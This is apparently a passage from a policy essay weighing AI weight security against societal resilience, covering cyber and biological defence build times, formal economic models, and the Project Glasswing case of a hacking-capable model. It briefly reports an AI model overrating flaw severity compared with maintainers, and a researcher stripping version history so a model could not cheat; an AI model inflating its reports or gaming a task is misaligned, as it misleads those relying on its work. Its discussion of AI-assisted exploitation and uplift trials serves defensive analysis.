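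Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes a more hopeful case. In October 2024, researchers at Censys, which maps the internet, found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities online, 40 of which anyone with a browser could operate. They told the software's vendor and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Utilities had secured 24% of the screens within nine days and 58% a few weeks later, and by the following May fewer than 6% remained open. But this was an easy case because there was only one vendor, a regulator made contact, and the fix was a change of settings instead of a patch.

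Legal deadlines help where they apply. Edwards found that federal agencies, which must follow CISA's deadlines, were 63% more likely to meet them than other organisations. In June 2026 CISA ordered agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but CyberScoop notes that agencies had 180 days to begin meeting the new timelines and that the order binds only them. Tenable's *What water utilities need to know about cybersecurity compliance* explains that the EPA's national inspection mandate for water utilities stalled in court.

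### The state of biological defences

The main biological defences all exist in part, and what holds them up is usually law, money or manufacturing.

**DNA synthesis screening** has been in development the longest. Leading DNA makers agreed to screen orders voluntarily in 2009, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, starting a year later. In May 2025, a new executive order told officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but the Parliament and member states must agree on them before they take effect.

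After more than fifteen years, screening was common but had gaps that attackers could use. In a test published in 2024 by Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The software to screen orders already exists. A law that required every supplier to use it, and checked compliance with test orders, could plausibly take effect in one to three years. Most of that time would be spent passing the law and getting small suppliers to comply.

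**Protective equipment** can accumulate faster. America's national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) in early 2020, while officials thought that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. By January 2022 it held over 750 million. This suggests that a government that spends freely can build a large stockpile in about two years. Buying before a crisis ought to be cheaper, but there is less urgency to pay for it then. Reusable respirators would reduce the number needed because they last longer.

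**Pathogen detection** is well developed for known germs. The CDC, the American public health agency, set up a national system for testing sewage in September 2020, about eight months after the country's first confirmed Covid case. These tests look for listed germs, so they could miss an engineered one. Finding an unknown germ requires sequencing whatever genetic material is in a sample and spotting something that is spreading. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research project, was doing this with sewage in 2025, but only at a modest number of sites. A national system of this kind would probably take two to four years to build, but this is a guess because no country has finished one.

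**Rapid vaccine production** has a target, proposed in 2021 by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, of 100 days from identifying a new threat to having a vaccine ready for first use. The Covid vaccines took more than three times as long. The target covers only the first doses, and reaching most of the world would take many more months, so a vaccine mainly helps in a long pandemic and does little in the first weeks.

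### Why guard physical steps?

An AI model can give someone instructions for making a weapon, but the person still has to get the materials. In an experiment Rescorla mentions, two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone, but they had no realistic way to obtain the nuclear material to build it. He concludes that defences against AI-assisted weapons will largely have to be physical, because nobody can stop determined people from using open-weight models. He suggests restricting access to ingredients, watching for attempts to buy them and checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

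A DNA supplier that refuses an order stops the customer whether their instructions came from a stolen model, a public one or a textbook. Defenders can also start on physical checks like this before anyone builds the model they are worried about.

This argument is weaker where the materials are ordinary or nobody can observe the physical step. Rescorla points out that many ingredients for chemical weapons are easy to buy, and that terrorists have made and used sarin, a nerve gas. DNA screening would lose much of its value if cheap machines let people make long sequences at home without any check. A physical check also has to leave time to act. Police can investigate a suspicious order over several days, but they can't do much about an attack that takes an hour.

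Cyberattacks involve no step like a DNA order that can be screened, but their targets can have physical defences. Microsoft reports that many water utilities returned to manual operation during attacks and kept delivering safe water. Staff who can run the pumps by hand protect against attacks using any model, including one that finds an unpatched flaw.

### When does the clock start?

An estimate of τ means little without a starting date. Moderna's 342 days, counted from January 2020, leave out decades of research on mRNA vaccines and earlier work on related coronaviruses that showed which protein to target. Without that research, the vaccine would have taken far longer.

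To compare τ with the time that security provides, we should count both from the day the weights first exist. If screening takes 24 months to put in place and lawmakers begin 10 months before the developer finishes its model, τ is 14 months. If instead nobody foresees the capability and the developer uses the model privately for four months before announcing it, defenders outside the company start four months after the model is finished, and τ is 28 months.

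For cyber, the start is fairly easy to date with tests like AISI's simulated company network. It is harder to date for biology, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work better than most experts and still be little help to a beginner in the lab.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their filters on dangerous biology switched off. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used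 AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but that difference just missed statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

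So the AI models of mid-2025 didn't make most novices competent at virology in eight weeks. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that the obstacle was partly hand skills that are hard to learn from text.

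The result is not reassuring about the models of late 2026, because most participants used models that were over a year older. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Newer models may make fewer of the errors in DNA sequences and materials that held participants back. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, or about AI that controls laboratory equipment. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the DNA fragments, so participants did not have to pass the physical checks that a real attacker would face.

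The trial is some evidence that the danger from complete beginners had not arrived by August 2025, but it can't show when it will. Screening and stockpiles take years to build, so waiting to start until a later trial shows a large effect would leave defenders far behind.

### Why finished defences decay

A defence can fall behind even if nobody neglects it. If an organisation fixes half of its open flaws each month, and researchers and attackers discover 100 new ones, its backlog settles at 200. If a better AI model raises discoveries to 400 a month, the backlog settles at 800, even though staff are then fixing four times as many flaws a month.

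Something like this has already happened. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of instances of exploited flaws in Verizon's data rose almost eightfold. Organisations fixed more than ever, but the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35% in the last year. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. His employer, Qualys, sells security software and has an interest in that conclusion, but three years of new tools and legal pressure barely changed how much organisations fix in the first week. Healthcare shows the same pattern. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Organizations Find More Cyber Risks Than They Can Fix* (2026) reports that the share of identified risks addressed by one security company's clients fell from 23.3% to 6.4% in a year.

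The decay in software may be temporary, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and AI tools might eventually find nearly all of them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term, since they have similar tools and can exploit a flaw before users install the fix. Developers also keep writing new code, which can contain new flaws. Until few flaws remain, a system can be fully patched one day and open to attack the next, as the PHP flaws of October 2026 showed.

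New capabilities can weaken biological defences too. Screening software mostly looks for DNA that resembles known threats. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the software missed many of them. Its makers then updated it to catch about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The fix was quick, but every supplier had to install it, and a better design tool could require another fix.

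Other defences weaken because they age or because governments stop funding them. Disposable respirators typically have a shelf life of about five years, so many of those bought in the rush of 2020 and 2021 have expired or soon will. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, so the country would probably take longer to respond to a new virus. A completion date should therefore come with a budget for upkeep and a date for the next test.

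Counted from a firm decision to act, with money available, rough build times are as follows.

| Measure | Estimated build time | Observable sign that it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Patching exploited flaws at technology companies | 1–3 months per flaw | Outside scans find almost no vulnerable machines |
| Patching or replacing hospital devices | 1–2 years, longer for unsupported equipment | An audit finds no device with a known exploited flaw on the network |
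| Taking water controls off the open internet | 6–9 months | Repeated scans find no control screen that a stranger can open |
| Manual operation at water utilities | 3–12 months | Staff run the plant by hand for a full day in an unannounced drill |
| Universal DNA synthesis screening | 1–3 years | Every supplier refuses disguised test orders |
| Respirators for essential workers | 1–2 years | An audit counts enough respirators that are still in date |
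| Detection of unknown pathogens | 2–4 years | The system finds a harmless test sequence that organisers planted secretly |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | 3–12 months to first doses, then a year or more for wide coverage | Most people at risk have had an effective dose |

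## Calculate whether the two reinforce or replace each other

Weight security and resilience can be complements or substitutes, depending mostly on whether the defences are already in place or still being built. Two small models show where the relationship changes from one to the other.

### Defences already in place

The expected loss from theft of the weights in a given year is the probability of theft, $p$, times the damage if theft occurs, $D$. If $p$ is 20% and $D$ is $100 billion, the expected loss is $20 billion, and halving $p$ would reduce it by $10 billion.

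Now suppose that better preparation has already halved the damage to $50 billion. The expected loss is then $10 billion, and halving the probability of theft saves only $5 billion. Halving the damage halves the benefit of any cut in theft risk, so security and resilience are substitutes here. The test from the umbrella and the raincoat gives the same answer, since both measures together save $15 billion and each alone saves $10 billion, and 15 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −5.

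In general, if $s$ is the amount of security and $r$ the amount of resilience, the harm prevented is

$$B(s,r) = p_0D_0 - p(s)\,D(r), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial s\,\partial r} = -p'(s)\,D'(r) < 0.$$

Security lowers $p$ and resilience lowers $D$, so both slopes are negative and their product is positive. The minus sign in front makes the whole expression negative, whatever the starting levels of security and resilience.

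This still holds if attackers can get the capability in other ways. If they have a 60% chance of doing so during the year, a theft makes a difference only in the remaining 40% of cases. Halving the probability of theft then saves $4 billion, or $2 billion if preparation has already halved the damage.

Even if security and resilience are substitutes, security can still be worth buying after resilience improves. Again ignoring the other routes, a security measure that costs $1 billion and halves the probability of theft is worth buying whether the damage would be $100 billion or $50 billion. Resilience would have to bring the damage below $10 billion before the measure cost more than the expected damage it prevented.

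### The same question in insurance economics

This model relies on a distinction from the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's 1972 paper *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, which uses "self-protection" for spending that lowers the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for spending that lowers its size. A burglar alarm is self-protection, and keeping the jewellery at the bank is self-insurance. If the loss is the harm from a theft of weights, weight security is self-protection and resilience is self-insurance.

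Ehrlich and Becker's best-known results are about market insurance, meaning a policy bought from a company. According to Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, they found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, but market insurance and self-protection could be complements. The second result surprises many people, who expect insured homeowners to become careless. According to Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, whether market insurance and self-protection are complements depends largely on whether insurers monitor self-protection and reward it with lower premiums. For example, a homeowner who gets a discount for fitting an alarm has a reason to buy both the alarm and the insurance.

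Neither result covers the pair that matters for AI, self-protection and self-insurance. Ehrlich and Yin show that, for a given optimal amount of market insurance, the optimal amounts of self-insurance and self-protection are substitutes, so if one rises, the other falls. The reasoning is easiest to follow without market insurance. A better way to prevent a loss leads people to spend more on prevention, and because the loss is then rarer, they spend less on limiting its size.

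They also show that risk aversion favours self-insurance. In the example above, halving the probability leaves a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, while halving the damage leaves a 20% chance of losing $50 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion either way, but a cautious society would prefer the smaller possible loss. It should therefore keep spending on resilience even when another dollar spent there reduces expected loss somewhat less than a dollar spent on security would. Risk aversion also makes the two stronger substitutes, because a cautious society regards a $50 billion loss as less than half as bad as a $100 billion one.

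These results are for losses of a single size. *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2026) finds that even market insurance and self-insurance may be complements when losses vary in size, provided that self-insurance does little to reduce large losses and the insurer's mark-up is high. Variation in size matters for AI too. Suppose 90% of the expected damage from a theft comes from rare catastrophes. Resilience that eliminated all the smaller harms but did nothing about the catastrophes would lower the value of preventing theft by only 10%.

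### Defences that are still under construction

The one-period model leaves out time, and weight security mostly provides time. Suppose instead that society is safe only if defenders finish building their defences before attackers get the capability. Attackers steal the weights at rate λ and get the same capability by other routes at rate μ, and the defences take τ months to build.

In a very short interval $dt$, the chance that attackers don't get the capability is $1-(\lambda+\mu)\,dt$. Multiplying these chances together for every interval up to τ gives the chance of safety:

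$$S = e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\tau}$$

If the two rates add up to 1/4 a month and the defences take four months, for instance, the chance of safety is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. (The rates apply continuously, so a rate of 1/4 a month means a 22% chance in any one month.)

A small cut in the theft rate raises the chance of safety by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial \lambda} = \tau\, e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\tau}.$$

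This is the product of two things: the number of months in which a theft would matter, τ, and the chance that attackers fail to get the capability throughout those months. Building faster lowers the number of months but raises the chance. To see which effect is larger, differentiate again:

$$\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial \lambda\,\partial \tau} = \big[(\lambda+\mu)\tau - 1\big]\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\tau}$$

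Security lowers λ and faster building lowers τ, so the two minus signs cancel and the expression keeps its sign. **Security and faster building are complements when (λ+μ)τ is above 1 and substitutes when it is below 1.**

Attackers get the capability after 1/(λ+μ) months on average. Securing weights and building societal resilience are complements when the defences take longer than that to build, or equivalently when the chance of finishing them in time is below 37%. Diminishing returns to spending on either one shrink the effect each has on the value of the other, but cannot reverse its sign.

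Ehrlich and Yin's result doesn't apply to this model, because both measures here are self-protection, meaning they lower the probability of a loss but don't change its size. Peter (2024) notes in a survey of the field, *The economics of self-protection*, that different self-protection activities may be substitutes or complements, depending on how they combine to change the probability.

The next table shows the value of one security improvement at different build times. The total rate starts at 1/4 a month, and the improvement cuts λ by 0.01 a month.

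| Build time | Chance of finishing in time | Gain from the cut in λ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.6 |
| 8 months | 14% | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 37% | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 78% | 0.8 |

The improvement helps most when the build takes four months, the same as the average wait. It helps about half as much when the build takes one month, because there is little time for a theft to happen. When the build takes two years, it makes almost no difference, because attackers will nearly always get the capability first anyway.

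### Two illustrations

Both cases below start with a build time of 12 months. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. In the first case, attackers move fast (λ = 1/12 and μ = 1/6). In the second, they move slowly (λ = μ = 1/48).

| | Fast attackers | Slow attackers |
|---|---|---|
| (λ+μ)τ at the start | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of safety at the start | 5% | 61% |
| After removing all risk of theft | 14% | 78% |
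| After halving the build time | 22% | 78% |
| After doing both | 37% | 88% |
| What both would give if the separate gains simply added up | 31% | 95% |

Against fast attackers, security and faster defence reinforce each other. Perfect security alone raises the chance of safety by 9 points, from 5% to 14%, but once defenders have halved the build time, it raises the chance by 15 points, from 22% to 37%. The two partly replace each other when attackers are slow, since perfect security adds 17 points before defenders speed up and 10 afterwards.

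The condition applies only to small changes. It still gives the right answer for the large changes here because (λ+μ)τ stays at or above 1 in the first case and at or below 1 in the second. When a change moves (λ+μ)τ from one side of 1 to the other, the four chances have to be calculated directly. For example, if λ and μ are both 1/12 and the build time is 12 months, (λ+μ)τ starts at 2. Either step alone raises the chance of safety from 14% to 37%, and both together raise it to 61%, almost exactly what adding the two gains would give.

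Two measures can be complements even when one of them adds very little. Suppose the rates are 0.9% a month for theft and 12.5% for other routes, as in the earlier example, and the build time is 18 months, which is within the range for hospital devices. Then (λ+μ)τ is about 2.4, so the two are complements, but perfect security raises the chance of safety only from 9.0% to 10.5%. If defenders first halve the build time, perfect security raises the chance from 29.9% to 32.5%. Security's benefit is then about 60% larger but still less than three points, whereas halving the build time adds about 21 points by itself. With a μ this high, speeding up the defences is the better choice for somebody choosing between the two, even though they are complements.

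### Why the models disagree

The models describe different kinds of resilience. In the one-period model, resilience limits the damage from a theft that happens today, whereas in the deadline model it has no effect until it is finished, and only the finish date varies.

A single formula can hold both. Let $D_{\text{early}}$ be the damage if attackers get the capability before the new defences are ready, and $D_{\text{late}}$ the smaller damage if they get it afterwards. If attackers will get it eventually by one route or another, the expected loss is

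$$(1-S)\,D_{\text{early}} + S\,D_{\text{late}} = D_{\text{early}} - S\,(D_{\text{early}} - D_{\text{late}}).$$

Security raises $S$, and the value of an increase in $S$ is its size multiplied by the gap between early and late damage. Suppose early access would cost $100 billion and late access $20 billion. A security measure that raises $S$ by ten percentage points then saves $8 billion. If the new defences turn out better than planned and late access costs only $10 billion, the same measure saves $9 billion. If preparations that already work cut the cost of early access to $50 billion, and late access still costs $20 billion, it saves only $3 billion.

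So it matters what the resilience money pays for.

| Resilience work | Example | Effect on the value of security |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the harm from early access | Water utility staff who can already run the pumps by hand | Lowers it |
| Making the finished defences stronger | DNA screening that will also catch disguised sequences | Raises it |
| Finishing the defences sooner | A law that makes small DNA suppliers screen a year earlier | Raises it if the build takes longer than the average wait, otherwise lowers it |

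Each of the two common intuitions about security and resilience is therefore right about some kinds of project, though many real projects are a mixture. For example, a hospital that replaces its old equipment gets a little safer with each replacement, but replacing all of it may take two years.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The condition that (λ+μ)τ must exceed 1 relies on the assumptions that rates are constant, that early access causes certain and immediate harm, and that unfinished defences are useless. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the last two matter most.

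**Constant rates.** In practice, μ starts near zero and rises. Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change*, give the formula for a rate that varies, in their case the rate of climate catastrophes. One adds up the rate over the whole period instead of multiplying it by the number of months:

$$S = e^{-\int_0^{\tau} h(t)\,dt}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the total rate at time $t$. For a cut in λ that lasts throughout the build, the same steps as before show that weight security and societal resilience are complements when $\tau\,h(\tau)$ is above 1. The condition now depends on the rate when the defences are due rather than the average rate over the whole build.

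Suppose the theft rate is 1/48 a month and no other route exists for six months, after which μ jumps to 1/3. If the build takes eight months, the chance of safety is 43%, and perfect security would add 8 points. Perfect security would add 12 points if defenders finished in six months, just before the other routes open, and 10 points if they finished in five. Cutting the build from eight months to six therefore increases the gain from security, which makes the two complements even though 43% is above the 37% line that applies to constant rates. When μ rises like this, security and speed are complements if defenders would otherwise finish shortly after an open-weight equivalent arrives, but substitutes if they will finish well before then.

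**Certain and immediate harm.** If early access leads to a catastrophe only one time in five, every gain is a fifth as large as it would be if catastrophe were certain. That could easily change whether a measure is worth adopting, but it doesn't change whether weight security and resilience are complements, because the joint gain and the separate gains shrink by the same proportion.

Assuming that the harm accumulates gradually makes a much bigger difference. Criminals with a capable hacking model might extort one victim after another, so that the total harm is proportional to the number of months between when they get the model and when defenders finish. In the case with fast attackers, this period of exposure averages 8.2 months. Perfect security shortens it by 1.4 months, and halving the build time shortens it by 5.3. Doing both shortens it by 6.0 months, which is less than their sum of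 6.7, so the two are now substitutes in a case where they were complements before.

When harm is proportional to exposure, the two are substitutes whatever the rates and build time. Finishing the defences a month sooner helps only if attackers would have had the capability during that month. Better security makes that less likely, so it reduces the benefit of finishing sooner. The two can therefore be complements only if the harm comes quickly compared with the time needed to build the defences. The release of an engineered virus might meet this requirement, since one early attack could do most of the damage, but a long wave of ransomware probably wouldn't.

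**No credit for partial defences.** Suppose that defenders make steady progress, and that a single attack does damage in proportion to the work still unfinished when attackers get the capability. If $x$ stands for (λ+μ)τ, the expected damage, as a share of the maximum, is

$$1 - \frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}.$$

By the same test, the dividing line is now about 1.8 instead of 1. With fast attackers, the expected damage starts at 68% of the maximum. Perfect security lowers it to 57%, halving the build time lowers it to 48%, and doing both lowers it to 37%. These gains almost exactly add up, so doing both no longer brings an extra benefit.

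Partial defences vary greatly in how much they protect. Patching half of a country's vulnerable computers protects roughly half of them from an indiscriminate attack, and because organisations install many patches early, the protection arrives sooner than it would if they patched at a steady rate. DNA screening is closer to all or nothing. If 36 of 38 suppliers refuse a dangerous order, a persistent customer can still go to the other two. The deadline model therefore suits screening better than it suits ordinary patching.

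These changes make complementarity less common than the simple condition implies, at least in cybersecurity, where much of the harm accumulates and partial defences help. The case for complementarity is stronger in biology, where defences take years and a single early attack could be disastrous. Even there, not every project is part of the race. Respirators already in a warehouse would limit the harm from an attack tomorrow, so they make preventing theft slightly less valuable.

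### The parallel with climate policy

Economists have spent longer studying whether mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) and adaptation (preparing for the warming that happens anyway) reinforce or replace each other. Bernardi and colleagues compare controls on AI capabilities to mitigation and resilience work to adaptation.

People in climate policy often call mitigation and adaptation complements, but Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, distinguish two meanings of the term. The looser one is that society should use both, and should do more of both if it expects worse damage, which simple economics supports. In the technical sense, two measures are complements if a fall in the cost of one makes it best to do more of both. This agrees with the test of marginal benefits used here, provided that each measure has its own separate cost. In a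 range of models, Ingham and colleagues found that mitigation and adaptation are generally substitutes in the technical sense, except when the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. Weight security may fit this exception, since it can give defenders more time and so spare them the expense of a rushed programme.

Tsur and Zemel study a catastrophe that could strike at any time. Mitigation lowers the rate at which it strikes, and adaptation lowers the damage. They find that, in the long run, the benefit of slightly reducing greenhouse gases is proportional to the damage the catastrophe would do, as in the one-period model. More adaptation therefore weakens the incentive to mitigate. But this result applies only after society has built up its defences, not during a race to finish building them.

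Thresholds can produce the opposite result. Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, examined flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. Where the climate changed smoothly and manageably, mitigation made adaptation more effective at keeping conditions within tolerable limits. This case is the closest climate parallel to the deadline model, because slowing the danger helps the defences cope with it. Where the effects varied over time, though, mitigation could make adaptation less productive for some periods.

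Other studies also find that adaptation and mitigation can be either complements or substitutes. *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation* treats mitigation as a single large decision made under uncertainty. Adaptation that reduces damage by a fixed proportion can then complement mitigation, although in the one-period model, halving the damage always makes the two substitutes. Fodha and Yamagami (2025), in *Mitigation or adaptation to climate change?*, find that the relationship depends on a country's level of development and its fiscal policy. For example, in a country with a low initial capital stock, the two are complements if the mitigation subsidy is low and substitutes if it is high.

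Weight security differs from cutting emissions because it mostly postpones a capability that attackers will get anyway, whereas lower emissions can permanently reduce how much the planet warms. Long-run climate models therefore leave out the main benefit of weight security, which is the time it gives defenders to finish their defences. The models are a reasonable guide to AI only for defences that already work.

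## Compare the estimates with Project Glasswing and the PHP flaws

Two events in 2026 provide a rough check on these estimates. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders an AI model that was unusually good at hacking and withheld it from everyone else, which gave those defenders a head start of several months. In October, serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, became public before most website owners could install a fix, so they had no head start.

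### What Anthropic's partners received

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

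In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered power, water and healthcare, which were barely represented in the original group.

When it launched the project, Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Some outside evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Using the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In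 wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, the model worked out how to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A criminal could have used this to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. He may be largely right about finding flaws, since Anthropic says that public models can already find large numbers of them. Mythos's clearer advantage was in turning flaws into working attacks, which is what the AI Security Institute's simulations test. That is also the ability defenders would most want to keep from criminals.

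### Flaws found, fixed and installed

In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most of these were in the partners' own software, and the May update gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them to a security mailing list. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

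| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

The figures for the two dates are not perfectly comparable. The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that the company had just removed many duplicates from the number reported.

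Still, the table shows that maintainers received reports faster than they fixed the flaws. Nearly seven months after the launch, they had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Between the two dates, they received roughly 650 reports a month and fixed about 100. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the reports still open in November, even if no more arrived.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of those 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms that will never need a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger about five months into the project. Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, but 421 on the dashboard. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings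 to only 51.3% of the same group. Patrick Garrity works for the security company VulnCheck, which sells competing information about software flaws, but anyone can check his counts against Anthropic's pages.

Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. The remaining flaws will probably take far longer, because the average can include only those that maintainers had already fixed. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

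Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning and repairing code, used a less capable public model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source projects rely on volunteers, who have to coordinate each fix with the outsiders who reported the flaw.

A fix protects users only once they install it. Anthropic cautions that its count of fixes doesn't show how widely people have installed them, and organisations are slow to install fixes even for flaws that criminals are already exploiting. The number of flaws that Project Glasswing has removed from the world's computers is therefore unknown, but certainly much smaller than the number found.

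### When others caught up

The head start began to shrink within weeks. In May, Google's researchers reported that a criminal group had used AI to help write an attack on a previously unknown flaw and was preparing to use the attack on a large scale. According to CyberScoop, Google was confident that the criminals had used neither Mythos nor Google's own model, Gemini. The criminals evidently didn't need a model as good as Mythos, but the case doesn't show that they had one, because Google couldn't tell whether AI had also found the flaw.

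By July, a commercially available model could do similar work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how Adam Kues, of the security firm Searchlight Cyber, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for a way into WordPress, the website software. He removed the code's version history so that the model couldn't cheat and let it run up to four agents for at least six hours. It found a way for an anonymous visitor to take over a standard WordPress site with no plugins. Kues published his report on 20 July, three and a half months after Project Glasswing launched.

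One success, with an expert in charge, doesn't prove that OpenAI's model matched Mythos overall. OpenAI also ran its model on its own servers, where it could filter requests and close accounts. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, which had no such controls, could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos could.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived only about three months later. This is consistent with the forecast, which was about many companies. But the head start over criminals depended on when the first such model became available, so it ended sooner than the forecast might suggest.

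### Why the head start depended on weight security

If someone had stolen the weights of Mythos Preview in April and posted them online, defenders would have lost their head start at once. Even by late May, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The thieves could have searched the same software with the same model and would presumably have found many of the same flaws.

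Anthropic's security was probably around SL3, which isn't designed to stop a leading state. Partners could also use the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This presumably put copies of the weights in more data centres, so the project's security depended on more than one company.

The unpublished reports were also worth stealing, because a thief with a list of several thousand unfixed flaws wouldn't need to run a model to find them. Anthropic seems to have recognised this danger, since for most findings its public ledger contains only a string of characters that can be used later to prove what the report contained but doesn't reveal it now.

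At least one group, the data-labelling contractors described earlier, used Mythos Preview without permission. Their access didn't end the head start, partly because they had only a key, which Anthropic could cancel.

But Project Glasswing is not a direct test of weight security. Anthropic made two separate choices in April. It withheld the model from the public, and it guarded the weights. To measure the benefit of withholding the model, one would compare what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April but kept the weights secure. To measure the benefit of guarding the weights, one would compare what happened with what would have happened if somebody had stolen them. The public also doesn't know whether any state seriously tried to steal the weights, so the security may have stopped a powerful attacker or may never have faced one.

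### Using the time well

In *Beyond Glasswing*, published in June in the online publication Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that defenders would waste the head start from restricted access unless somebody organised its use. They compare restricted access to a lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. A hospital or water utility that does nothing during the head start would be in a similar position when that time runs out.

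They want a government-backed programme like Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated America's Covid vaccines, and it would have three parts.

One way to choose whom to help first is by how many others they can protect. A cloud provider or security contractor with thousands of customers can protect all of them by improving its own tools. Another way is by how much harm an attack on them would cause, which would put energy, water, transport and communications ahead of shopping malls. Software that many sectors share also deserves priority, as do the devices at the edge of company networks, which had the four most exploited flaws of 2024.

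A water utility can't do much with access to a general AI model. It needs a tool adapted to its equipment and tested without endangering the water supply. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that America's national laboratories should provide realistic simulations of control systems for such tests. They point to an ARPA-H programme that is spending over $40 million on automatic patching for hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, to give companies a reason to develop them.

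**Distributing the tools.** Many hospitals and ports lack the staff to install a new tool, even a free one. Ee and Kraprayoon propose paying engineers to work inside these organisations. They would also include allied countries, since most of the original partners were large American firms.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue by analogy here, and they don't estimate what the programme would cost or how many months it would save. But the dashboard supports their main claim, because it shows that far more flaws have been found than fixed. It also suggests adding money for maintainers to the list. For open-source software, much of the delay comes before there is a fix to distribute, while a volunteer checks the report and writes the fix. Money for maintainers might therefore save more time than engineers at hospitals would, at least until the backlog shrinks.

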